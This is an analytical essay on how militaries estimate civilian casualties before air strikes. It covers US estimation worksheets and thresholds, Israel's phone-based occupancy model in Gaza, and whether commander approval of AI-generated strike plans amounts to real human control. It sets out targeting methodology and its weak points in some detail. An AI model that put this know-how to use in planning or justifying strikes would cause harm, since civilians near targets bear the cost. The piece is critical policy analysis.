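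The densities, however, describe normal life. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the densities reflect cultural norms for each activity and use standard maximum values, which should make them cautious in peacetime. But war changes where people sleep. If 300 displaced people have moved into the affected part of the school, the correct night figure is 90 rather than 15, and staff working from the table would choose the most dangerous hour. The instruction allows analysts to replace the table's value with recent observations of who comes and goes ("pattern of life" in military terms). This requires someone to watch the school, and the refined estimate is valid only while the observed pattern continues.

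Because the casualty factor has only two values, a small change in the aimpoint can cause a large jump in the estimate. If planners move the aimpoint a metre and the inner disc now touches the flats, the factor for that building rises from 0.25 to 1.0 and its contribution to the night estimate rises from 15 to 60, although the danger to the residents has hardly changed. The worksheet also has no space for a range, so a commander sees "15" whether the staff watched the building for a week or took the density from a table.

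The estimate also combines deaths and injuries. Fifteen casualties could mean fifteen dead or fifteen people with wounds that need treatment, and most officers would probably weigh those outcomes differently against the value of a fuel depot.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge the method's limits. It assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. It does not count people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians or passengers in passing cars. It also leaves out secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently predict what will happen when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel. A strike on an ammunition store in a town could therefore destroy the surrounding street despite a low casualty estimate.

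The standard radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat open ground the dangerous distance can be significantly larger than the published value, and deserts, jungles and hard soils may also change the effects. A moving vehicle may be closer to a house by the time the weapon arrives, so the analyst has to allow for the weapon's flight time and the vehicle's speed. The instruction's only guidance on this is to use "an appropriate amount of conservatism".

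The requirement for such an estimate doesn't apply to attacks with tank guns, or with aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres fired directly at a target. The law of war still applies to these attacks.

When time is short, a forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew may make a field estimate and report it verbally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates more risk, and typically do not authorise level 4 analysis for it. They want at least one certified analyst among those approving the strike. Commands that attack a large share of their targets dynamically may depend on field estimates more often than one would expect from the formal procedure.

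Software can speed up most of this work, and the instruction already provided for automated tools in 2015. A computer can draw the circles and multiply the numbers faster and more reliably than a tired analyst, but it needs accurate positions for the protected sites on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from coarser satellite images aren't accurate enough. A school plotted 40 metres from its true position can fall outside the circle, and the software will then show nothing civilian inside it.

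Checking the radii, densities and factors individually does not show whether together they predict real casualties. Analysts have urged the Pentagon since 2010 to validate its tools with real-world data, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*.

### Casualty thresholds

In the 2015 instruction, the casualty threshold is the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The Secretary of Defense or the President can set it for an operation, and if they don't, the regional commander may. The analyst compares the day, night and event estimates with this threshold. If at least one estimate is at or below it, the target is "5 low" and the force may attack at the time that estimate covers. If all the estimates are above it, the target is "5 high" and the Secretary of Defense or the President decides whether to attack, unless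 they have delegated the decision.

The threshold determines who decides whether to approve a strike, and has no bearing on whether the strike is lawful. If the threshold is 20, killing five civilians to destroy one lorry could still be disproportionate, while a strike expected to kill 25 might be lawful if the target were important enough. An officer who assumes that a strike is proportionate because its estimate is below the threshold has not made the judgement the law requires.

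A threshold also gives the staff a reason to lower the estimate. If the first estimate is 24 and the limit is 20, they may choose a smaller bomb, a delayed fuze or a different hour, all of which can protect people. They may also decide that the neighbouring house is of a stronger type, or that a wall shields it, which removes it from the calculation. Such a correction may be accurate, but it lowers the estimate without making anyone safer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that assuming stronger buildings can lower the estimate, and they require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. When an estimate is just below the threshold, the commander should ask what the first estimate was and what changed.

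According to Defense Daily, the US military removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Commands can still set other criteria for referring a strike to a higher level. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told the outlet that having such a value forces people to discuss what harm is acceptable in a given theatre. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and strikes. It was defending the accuracy of the number and did not address Holewinski's concern about who has to discuss it.

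Israel loosened its limits on civilian harm within hours of the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the military had begun to allow strikes on relatively low-ranking Hamas members that would harm up to 20 civilians, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Raising the threshold moved decisions down the chain of command, because an officer who previously had to ask permission for such a strike could now approve many of them a day.

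Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in the world. The intensity of the bombing and the density of Gaza's cities must account for some of the difference. The count can't show whether the estimates were wrong. A strike that killed 15 civilians may have matched its forecast, because the rules allowed up to 20. To determine whether a high death toll came from a permissive threshold or a bad estimate, an investigator would need the forecast for each strike, which Israel has not published.

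### The phone-based model in Gaza

A threshold of 20 restrains an attacker only if the estimate is roughly right. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes, from media reports, how the Israeli military estimated the number of civilians in a building. It had long divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. An automated system counted the active phones in each sector from the signals reaching mobile phone towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate the share of residents who remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that every building in the sector had emptied at the same rate:

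people in the building = pre-war residents × share remaining in the sector

If half of the neighbourhood had left, a building that once housed ten people would be estimated to hold five. Just Security reports that before bombing a building, the military typically did not watch it to see how many people were there, and that it used other intelligence on civilian presence at the time of a strike only in exceptionally rare cases.

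The approach makes some sense, because over a million people were moving around a war zone and an estimate based only on pre-war residents would have been far too high for an evacuated district. Comparing phone use with pre-war levels also partly accounts for small children, who don't carry phones, since the ratio can still be right if whole families leave together. The method fails when the people who stay are mostly those without phones, such as the very old.

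Power cuts are a more serious problem. Suppose half of a sector's residents remain, but half of their phones are dead or can't reach a tower. The system detects only a quarter of the pre-war activity. Unless someone corrects for the outage, the estimate for a building with 20 people inside will be 10. Outages were frequent in Gaza, and they may well have been worst where the fighting was heaviest.

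The pre-war figures were doubtful as well. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data seemed to come from the military's system for monitoring evacuation. The population figures matched a census about ten years old, and more than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since then. Human Rights Watch could not be certain what the data were for, but if the model used them, many estimates started from a population figure that was too low.

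Even with perfect phone data and an up-to-date census, the model would still be flawed because people in a war don't spread themselves evenly. Suppose ten buildings each had 40 residents before the war, and a quarter of those residents remain in the sector. That leaves 100 people, and the model predicts 10 per building. With a threshold of 20, the force may strike any of the ten.

Suppose the 100 people have gathered in three of the buildings, perhaps because those have basements or a working well. Each of the three holds about 33 people and the other seven are empty. The estimate for each building is still 10, so a strike on a crowded one falls below the threshold of 20 even though the true number is well above it.

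The model's total is still right, since it predicted 100 people in the ten buildings and 100 are there. Its estimate is 10 too high for each of the seven empty buildings and about 23 too low for each of the three crowded ones, and these errors cancel out. Someone who checked the model against the sector's total population would conclude that it worked well, though it was wrong about every building.

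The way a force chooses its targets makes this worse. If it picked one of the ten buildings at random, the average number of people inside would be 10, as the model predicts. But a force hunting a Hamas member strikes a building because it thinks he is inside, which makes it more likely to choose an occupied building. In this example, all 100 residents are in buildings with about 33 people each. Evidence that the target is at home is also evidence that the building has not emptied as others nearby have, and a sector-wide average does not take that into account.

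The American density tables have a similar weakness because they are based on a typical number of people for each type of building. But they use standard maximum values, which under the instruction analysts should replace with current observations where they have them. The Gaza model started from the number of recorded residents and adjusted it downwards. That can be more accurate in an emptying city, but it removes the margin that would have protected people who had moved in with their neighbours.

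### The argument over statistical estimates

The Israeli military had not directly addressed the legal questions about this model when Just Security published its analysis, so the article set out a likely defence. The military would probably argue that it had no practical way to get better intelligence, at least in the first days of the war, and that a statistical estimate was better than none. It would add that Hamas used human shields and failed to protect civilians, and that this limited the feasible precautions.

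Just Security accepts that these points may hold in some cases, perhaps many, but argues that they don't give the military a general licence to attack without looking for information it could reasonably obtain. Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide. Drones covered it around the clock, and the article claims that the military could put any building under surveillance within minutes. The article also cites an Israeli commission's review of the 2002 attack that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. The commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put adequate resources into assessing the expected harm to civilians.

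The disagreement is largely about what "feasible" requires. A drone can't count a family that stays indoors, and a force striking hundreds of targets a day may not have enough drones to watch each one for hours. But watching the ten buildings in the example for an hour would probably show people going in and out of three of them. That wouldn't give a headcount, but it would show that 10 was the wrong figure for those three. A shortage of drones is also a weaker objection when the target is a family home that the force could strike tomorrow instead of today.

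The critics' case also has a gap, because the treaty requires attackers to verify what the target is but doesn't expressly require them to count the people nearby. Critics derive that requirement from the broader duties to take constant care of civilians and to take all feasible precautions. Israel isn't a party to the treaty, and its own definition of precautions omits "constant care" and the word "all". The International Committee of the Red Cross regards both duties as customary law that binds every state.

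The Just Security article proposes using statistics alongside drone footage and other intelligence, and correcting the formula with what the force learns after strikes. Statistics can estimate totals accurately. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month, when intelligence reports had put it at 1,400. German records later gave a figure of 245. But an estimate of monthly production doesn't show how many tanks are in a particular barn, and the officer in Gaza needed to know about a particular building.

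Israeli and American officers reportedly warned senior Israeli officials several times that the model was inaccurate. Under the reasonable commander standard, a junior officer who had never heard those warnings might reasonably have relied on an estimate of 10. Senior officials who received the warnings and kept the model in use would find it much harder to argue that their reliance was reasonable.

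### The estimate assumes the right target

The US method starts by checking that somebody has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the analysis stops. The casualty analyst confirms that somebody else has made the identification, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not make the analyst responsible for it. The analyst then calculates the harm around whatever is described in the target folder.

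An error at that stage can leave the victims out of the calculation. The method counts people in the buildings around the target, but counts those inside it only if the staff have recorded that civilians use it or that human shields may be there. Suppose a school with 200 people inside appears in the folder as a barracks. The nearest other building is 60 metres from the edge of the school, outside the bomb's 50-metre effect radius, so the result is "3 low". Nobody calculates a casualty figure, and the plan does not reach a threshold that would send it to a higher level.

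Every later step can be correct even if the folder describes the building wrongly. The staff may have the right radius, the right fuze and coordinates accurate to a metre, and a second analyst who repeats the work will get the same answer. If the folder had described the building as a school that the enemy also used, the staff would have entered the 200 people on the first line of the worksheet with a casualty factor of 1.0, and if it had described it simply as a school, the building would have been on the no-strike list.

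Misidentification also invalidates the other half of the proportionality judgement, the military advantage. If the man in a Gaza apartment is not a fighter, killing him brings no such advantage, and an accurate estimate of how many neighbours would die with him can't make the strike lawful.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in a 2015 footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most incidents of harm to civilians result from misidentified targets, but they gave no figures. If this is still true, a commander with five minutes to approve a strike would do better to check what the building is, who identified it and how recently anyone looked than to check the arithmetic behind the casualty figure.

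| Input | Who can check it before the strike | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon, warhead and fuze | The commander, by comparing the plan with what the aircraft will carry | Whether the weapon will work as designed |
| Coordinates | The commander, by asking for their source and stated error and looking at them on an image | Whether the building at those coordinates is the one the force means to attack |
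| Date of the latest image | The commander, by reading it | What has changed since then |
| Identification of the target | The commander can ask who made it, when and from what evidence | Whether it is true |
| Effect radius | Staff, by looking it up again for the same weapon and fuze | Effects on unusual ground, and secondary explosions |
| Affected floor area and casualty factor | Staff, by measuring the buildings again | People hurt outside the affected area |
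| Population density, or share of residents remaining | Staff can confirm that they used the right table or sector | Whether the average fits this building on this day |
| The multiplication and the total | Staff, by repeating the calculation | Every error in the numbers that went into it |
| Who is inside at the moment of impact | Nobody in time, although surveillance can narrow the range | The actual number of people at risk |
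| Who is walking or driving past | Nobody in time, although the crew may see some of them and abort | Anyone who arrives after the weapon's release |

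## The case that a commander's approval is real control

A commander can check which bomb the aircraft will carry and the date of the latest photograph, but has to trust most of a casualty estimate. The US Defense Department, many officers and some scholars accept this and still regard the commander's approval as real control over a strike. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, according to Lyngaas. His statement is only an assertion, but a serious argument supports it, about when people may reasonably rely on something they can't check.

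### Relying on other people's work

Commanders have always approved attacks based on estimates they could not confirm. An air force general in 1944 could not repeat the work of his photo interpreters, but nobody thinks he therefore lacked control of his bombers.

Older staff work had serious weaknesses too. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, writes in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War fired Scud missiles and drove away before American forces could hit them. If approval counts as control only when the commander can verify the estimate, hardly any commander has ever controlled an air strike.

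The law doesn't require verification of that kind. It has always let a reasonable commander rely on other people's conclusions. Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that AI, like humans, is only as good as the data it can draw on. If a commander may rely on an analyst's identification of a building, it would be odd for the law to rule out relying on a program with an equal or better record.

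Most of the argument depends on that record. A doctor prescribes based on a blood test without redoing the chemistry because somebody has compared the test's results with the truth many times and knows how often it is wrong.

Given such a record, a commander who is worse than the staff at reading images can still improve the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff and its software propose 100 buildings as military targets and are right about 95 of them. The commander takes a quick look at each image and is right 70% of the time. If the commander's mistakes are independent of the staff's, the 100 plans divide like this:

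| | Commander agrees with the plan | Commander doubts the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The building is military (95 plans) | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| The building is civilian (5 plans) | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The commander doubts 32 plans, and the staff is right about 28.5 of them. Cancelling all 32 would stop about eight sound strikes for every mistaken one. The commander can instead send them back for a proper second review, without recalculating anything personally. If that review finds every mistake, the number of civilian buildings the force bombs falls from 5 to 1.5.

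This works only if the commander has time to send back a third of the plans, and if the commander's errors are independent. Two people who look at the same old photograph will probably make the same mistake. An experiment at West Point has tried to find out whether officers doubt the right plans in practice.

Commanders may also know things that aren't in the target folder. Houston Cantwell, now a retired Air Force brigadier general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. As he recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, bombing the buildings would have complied with the law and the rules of engagement. He and his wingman held off because they could see that the fire wasn't destroying any vehicles, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the firing positions.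 Most approving commanders are far from the scene, but they know the campaign and can refuse a lawful strike if they judge that it isn't worth the harm.

Software may deserve this kind of trust more than people do, because it is easier to test. A developer can run a detector on 10,000 old images overnight and count its mistakes. Few commands could test an analyst that way, and the analyst will probably move to another post within a few years. But a fault in the software affects every command that uses it, while a careless analyst affects only the folders he or she handles.

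### Saving time for the hard cases

Software that does the routine staff work should leave people more time for the plans that need thought. Suppose a team has 50 staff hours for 100 targets, or 30 minutes each. If software cuts the work on 80 routine targets to 5 minutes each, that leaves 130 minutes for each of the other 20. In that time, an analyst can ask for new imagery or call the person who identified the target.

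Slow approval has drawbacks too. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners working on Syria in 2015 could wait over 45 days for approval of a target. He also said restrictive rules led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. But Deptula blames policy for both problems and says neither intelligence nor technology was the limiting factor in Afghanistan, so it isn't clear that faster software would have helped.

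A command can also use the saved time to take on more targets. If the team in the example handles 600 targets instead of 100, it has 5 minutes for each, including the difficult ones. Official plans tend to favour this. The targeting doctrine of April 2026, as Bloomberg quotes it, expects AI to shorten the path from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the United States carried out precision strikes in Iran at a higher rate than ever before, and warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions.

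The argument still holds, because a commander could choose to reserve time for hard cases. But the benefit depends on that choice, which buying the software doesn't guarantee.

### Using data to spare civilians

Advocates also claim that AI can reduce civilian deaths. President Trump made this claim in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

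Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, bases the case on past mistakes. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski started from the ways military operations harm civilians and looked for points where software could help, for example by warning a crew that people have entered the area since the staff made its estimate. This approach has the merit of targeting errors that forces actually make, but it produced proposals for tools rather than evidence of what they achieve in use.

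Palantir was demonstrating something similar in June 2025. Its Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses which datasets it searches, but the no-strike list is always included. Because that list can be out of date, the company sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs, and material from journalists and aid workers. An optional AI feature looks through such material for signs of civilians, and the officer confirms or rejects each result.

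Software suits this work because no analyst will search the local news for each of a thousand targets. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope for software that would automatically compare target folders with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. If a building is listed as a barracks in the folder but as a school on the public map, that check should catch the mismatch.

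But the user also decides how wide the circle is and how often the check runs. A narrow search of an old list will find nothing, and the plan will appear to have passed. Families sheltering in a basement may not appear in any of the data. The engineers and officers in the magazine's account also gave no figures for civilian deaths with and without the tool.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians. She would like it to model how a weapon would damage infrastructure, based on local building materials and terrain. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to study who lives around the target. Deptula welcomes the tools but says he would not use them against an invasion force crossing the Taiwan Strait. He expects thousands or tens of thousands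 of targets a day in that war, and thinks few civilians would be near the main ones. If he is wrong about the civilians, commanders would be dropping the checks in the war where they had the least time to think.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main official statement of this view is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that human judgment does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander may exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and leave selecting individual targets to the machine.

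The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version, after a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements had publicly said the opposite. The 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. The confusion has lasted. When Lyngaas asked about the legal guidance for AI in war, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said a human operator had always been in the loop. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives Britain's equivalent phrase as "appropriate human oversight", which is no more exact.

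The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Weapons subject to the directive's special review process need approval before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023.

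It is hard to tell how much this process restrains anyone. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review under the original version (*Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about its reviews since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems.

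The larger difficulty for machine-generated strike plans is that the directive covers only weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, cueing them to an operator and ranking them, so the directive can apply to targeting software that is part of a weapon. It apparently doesn't cover a separate program such as Maven, which gives staff officers a list. The closest rules for that kind of software are Pentagon AI guidelines from 2020. Lyngaas quotes them as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment" in the use of AI, but they don't define the phrase either.

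Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the update would protect against the risks of using targeting recommendations from decision-support software, so the new version may cover more than the old one.

Congress may also define the phrase. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A commander's staff could check those records. The House version is less specific, and Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, as The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National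 Security Outlook* (2026) reports.

### Strategy, doctrine and training

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is mostly about speed. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where AI doesn't behave quite as its users intend, and it aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth also ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. In March, his deputy, Steve Feinberg, issued a memo aimed at securing stable funding for Maven and accelerating AI-enabled decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). When the department announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting in June, Stanley promised it would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

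Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a business blog, claims that the joint doctrine approved in April moves the human from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The doctrine is almost certainly the new edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*. Bloomberg's original report supports a weaker claim, because the passage about AI initiating actions is in a chapter on the future.

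The doctrine's current requirements for commanders are fairly conventional. Commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. They must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also states that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them. Commanders still have to work out how much reliance on AI is too much.

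The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closer to an answer. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI or approve its use. They should learn enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's output). This clause covers approving commanders, and it applies to decision-support software as well as weapons. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, according to Wondrasek, but it is not legally binding. Training commanders in a system's limits also requires that someone has already identified those limits.

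### Reliability in the conditions of the strike

Trust in a source is justified only if someone has measured its reliability in conditions like those of the strike. Official policy reflects this principle. Trump's memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and calls performance that also holds up outside the intended conditions robustness.

In the earlier example, the commander was right to defer to the staff on most of the 32 doubtful plans because the staff had a 95% record. Suppose that record came from tests on fixed bases in clear weather, and that in the current campaign, with smoke and camouflage, the staff and software are right only 60% of the time. If the commander's quick look is still right 70% of the time, the commander now doubts 46 plans, and 28 of those doubts are correct. The other 54 plans include 12 civilian buildings.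 The folders could look the same in both situations, because a detector can display the same confidence scores even when it is less accurate. The Air Force's experimental system was overconfident in roughly this way.

A system's reliability can vary with conditions such as the sensor, the terrain, the type of target, enemy deception and the software version. Measuring reliability in each combination takes many checked cases. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases right in a row, so testers need roughly 300 cases without a mistake before they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. At a thousand strikes a day, a 1% error rate would still mean ten wrong targets daily.

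The Pentagon's policy of adopting new models quickly makes such a record harder to build, because every new model starts without one. A model that reaches the armed forces within 30 days of its release may have done well in the developer's tests, but nobody can yet know how often it misreads a target folder in this war. The memorandum requires standard testing methods, with drafts due in early October 2026. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds.

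Defenders of approval can answer that commanders have rarely had such figures for human analysts either, which is a fair reason not to hold software to a higher standard. But a commander who has worked with an analyst for months has some sense of how careful that person is, and can ask a question and hear any hesitation in the reply. With software, the commander depends much more on test results. Fecteau, who defends the human role, still worries that AI recommendations create "an aura of probabilistic certainty" and that reviewers will confirm the output when they should challenge it.

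Casualty estimates are harder to check than target identifications. Later imagery or captured documents may show what a building was. But checking a forecast of three casualties requires someone to count the dead and injured, and a force that attacks from the air may never reach the site.

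## The case that approval is only nominal

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer, argues that an officer who receives the expected harm as a number tends to stop making the judgement that the law demands, and that AI makes this worse by producing more numbers, faster. Her argument would hold even if every number were right, so a good test record, which would settle many doubts about relying on software, would not settle hers. Marta Bo, who has written with her, takes a similar view, as do campaigners at Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Their arguments differ in places, but all agree that an officer can approve a strike without exercising much judgement about it.

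### How a number changes the question

The treaty forbids "excessive" harm, and the officer has to work out what that means for a particular target on a particular day. Dorsey calls this a qualitative judgement. It depends on training, experience and legal advice, and in its commentary on the treaty the Red Cross tells commanders to rely on "common sense and good faith". Besides casualties, the officer must weigh damage to civilian property, and Dorsey would add displacement, mental harm and lost livelihoods, though not everyone reads the rule that broadly. A casualty estimate of 18 includes none of these other harms, and an officer who starts from that number may never consider, for example, damage to a water main under the street.

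If the casualty threshold is 20, the officer can also ask whether the estimate of 18 is below it. Unlike the question of whether the harm is excessive, this has a quick and certain answer, and Dorsey expects busy people to drift towards it. She also expects anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. An officer who has heard "18" and then learns that a family has moved into the yard may adjust the estimate to 22 when they should start again.

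The duty to take precautions suffers most. Dorsey regards proportionality as a last safeguard, for the harm that remains after the staff have done everything feasible to avoid it. A threshold reverses that order, as a simple example with invented figures shows. Assume that each of these attacks would destroy the target:

| Attack | Casualty estimate | Below the threshold of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 18 | Yes |
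| Large bomb at 3 a.m. | 6 | Yes |
| Small bomb at 3 a.m. | 2 | Yes |

The law favors the small bomb at night, but all three attacks fall below the threshold of 20 expected civilian casualties. If the staff send up only the noon plan, an officer who compares its estimate with the threshold will approve it. Over 100 such strikes, the force should expect 1,800 casualties instead of 200, and none of the strikes would have gone to a higher level for approval.

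Speed and volume strengthen both effects. An officer with two minutes for each plan has no time to ask about alternatives, and software that presents a few ranked options doesn't show how many others it discarded. Dorsey also warns that the limits can gradually rise. Once commanders regularly accept 18 casualties for a minor target, that number starts to look normal, and the staff plan the next round of strikes on that basis. Israel's limit of 20 for relatively junior Hamas members is the kind of case she has in mind.

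The law requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force can't use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method of attack that leaves no time to verify targets. This seems right for a building that has been on a target list for ten years. It is less convincing for a missile launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy's actions limit the time available.

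Dorsey also worries that commanders will lose the skill of judging harm for themselves. She cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support. The finding is suggestive but provides little evidence about officers.

### Counting since Vietnam

Dorsey traces the problem to the Vietnam War rather than to AI. During the war, the US military used a data system called the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on matters such as enemy presence and government control. Officials used the scores to measure progress in pacifying the countryside. But the scores relied on subjective reports, some people manipulated them, and they poorly reflected conditions in the villages. The underlying mistake was to treat whatever couldn't be counted as if it didn't matter. Critics later called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the defense secretary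 at the time.

"Collateral damage" became an American military euphemism for civilian harm in the same era. Staff began estimating it, at first mainly for infrastructure and later for deaths. In the late twentieth century, planners adopted network-centric warfare, the idea that linking sensors, commanders and weapons would let a force decide and strike faster than its enemy. After 2001 the United States used drones for "signature strikes" on people whose pattern of behaviour looked hostile, often without knowing who they were. Its staff estimated the harm with a program nicknamed Bugsplat.

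The US military reportedly used a civilian casualty threshold of 30 in the Iraq war that began in 2003. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the threshold varied with the type of target and the density of the area.

This history helps Dorsey show that AI is speeding up an old habit. It also means that removing the software would not end the habit. The Vietnam scores failed partly because the data were bad, which supports collecting better data as much as it supports counting less.

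### Thresholds as a trigger for review

Defenders of the present system reply that Dorsey misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which is to determine who must approve a strike. That officer still has to apply the law. Some US operations have set the threshold at zero, so a commander had to seek approval before any strike expected to harm even one civilian. It is hard to see that rule as permission to kill civilians. Sarah Holewinski objected to dropping the cutoff value because the value had made people discuss how much harm was acceptable.

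Commanders without casualty estimates make mistakes too. They still form some idea of the harm, perhaps from one glance at a photograph, and can anchor on that just as easily. Purely qualitative judgements are also hard to review afterwards. If two officers disagree about whether bombing a depot beside a market would be excessive, an investigator may struggle to say which was careless. With an estimate of 15 civilian casualties, the investigator could at least compare the number with the outcome.

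The best-known recent errors do not clearly support the critics either. Branka Marijan, a researcher who shares many of Dorsey's concerns, concedes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that outdated intelligence, not AI, probably caused the US strike on the Iranian girls' school.

Dorsey accepts that nobody designed thresholds to define lawful harm. Her claim is about how they affect the people who use them, so pointing to their purpose doesn't refute it. How strongly a number or a recommendation influences an officer's judgement is an empirical question that experiments on automation bias, unlike legal argument, can partly answer.

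The reply is weakest on precautions, because a threshold doesn't prompt anyone to ask for a less harmful attack, such as one with an estimate of 2 civilian casualties. But a force could fix much of that while still using numerical thresholds, by requiring every plan to state the least harmful alternative and why the staff rejected it.

### Who takes the blame

A second argument concerns the legal responsibility of the officer who signs. In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh, a research analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, imagines software that has learned to recognise a hospital as a command centre, and asks who should answer for the attack. In her scenario, the commander had almost no time and saw a confidence score close to 100%. The analyst had no access to the data behind the match, and the programmer had written the algorithm months or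 years earlier. Singh thinks legal responsibility falls by default on the final operator, who could not realistically have predicted or prevented the attack on the hospital.

This overstates the criminal law, since an officer who relied in good faith on a wrong estimate may have broken no rule. But armed forces also assign blame through inquiries, reprimands and lost promotions, and the public does so through the press. None of these has to apply the standard of the reasonable commander.

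Blaming the officer who approved a strike also protects the people who chose the software, set the threshold and decided how many targets the force would attack each day. If every inquiry blames only the officer, those people have less reason to change anything, and the next officer will use the same software and have the same two minutes to decide.

Singh proposes three tests of whether an officer has real control:

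- **Comprehension.** The officer can explain why the system recommended this target, what data it used and where it tends to fail. It might, for example, be unable to tell a man with a weapon from a man with a shovel.
- **Time.** The officer has long enough to make a legal assessment.
- **Legal agency.** The officer is free to refuse, even when the system reports high confidence.

The time test is the easiest to apply, because a command can log how long each review takes. The reported reviews of about 20 seconds in Gaza would surely fail it. Comprehension is much harder to establish when a language model has ranked the targets. Almost any force can claim to pass the third test, the authority to refuse, because every officer has that authority on paper.

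### Why a ban on autonomous weapons would miss the problem

Most diplomatic work on military AI has concerned autonomous weapons. The United Nations expert group that discusses them limits the term to weapons that find and attack targets without an operator's involvement in those steps. A system therefore falls outside that description if an officer has to press a single button, even if software did all the work before that.

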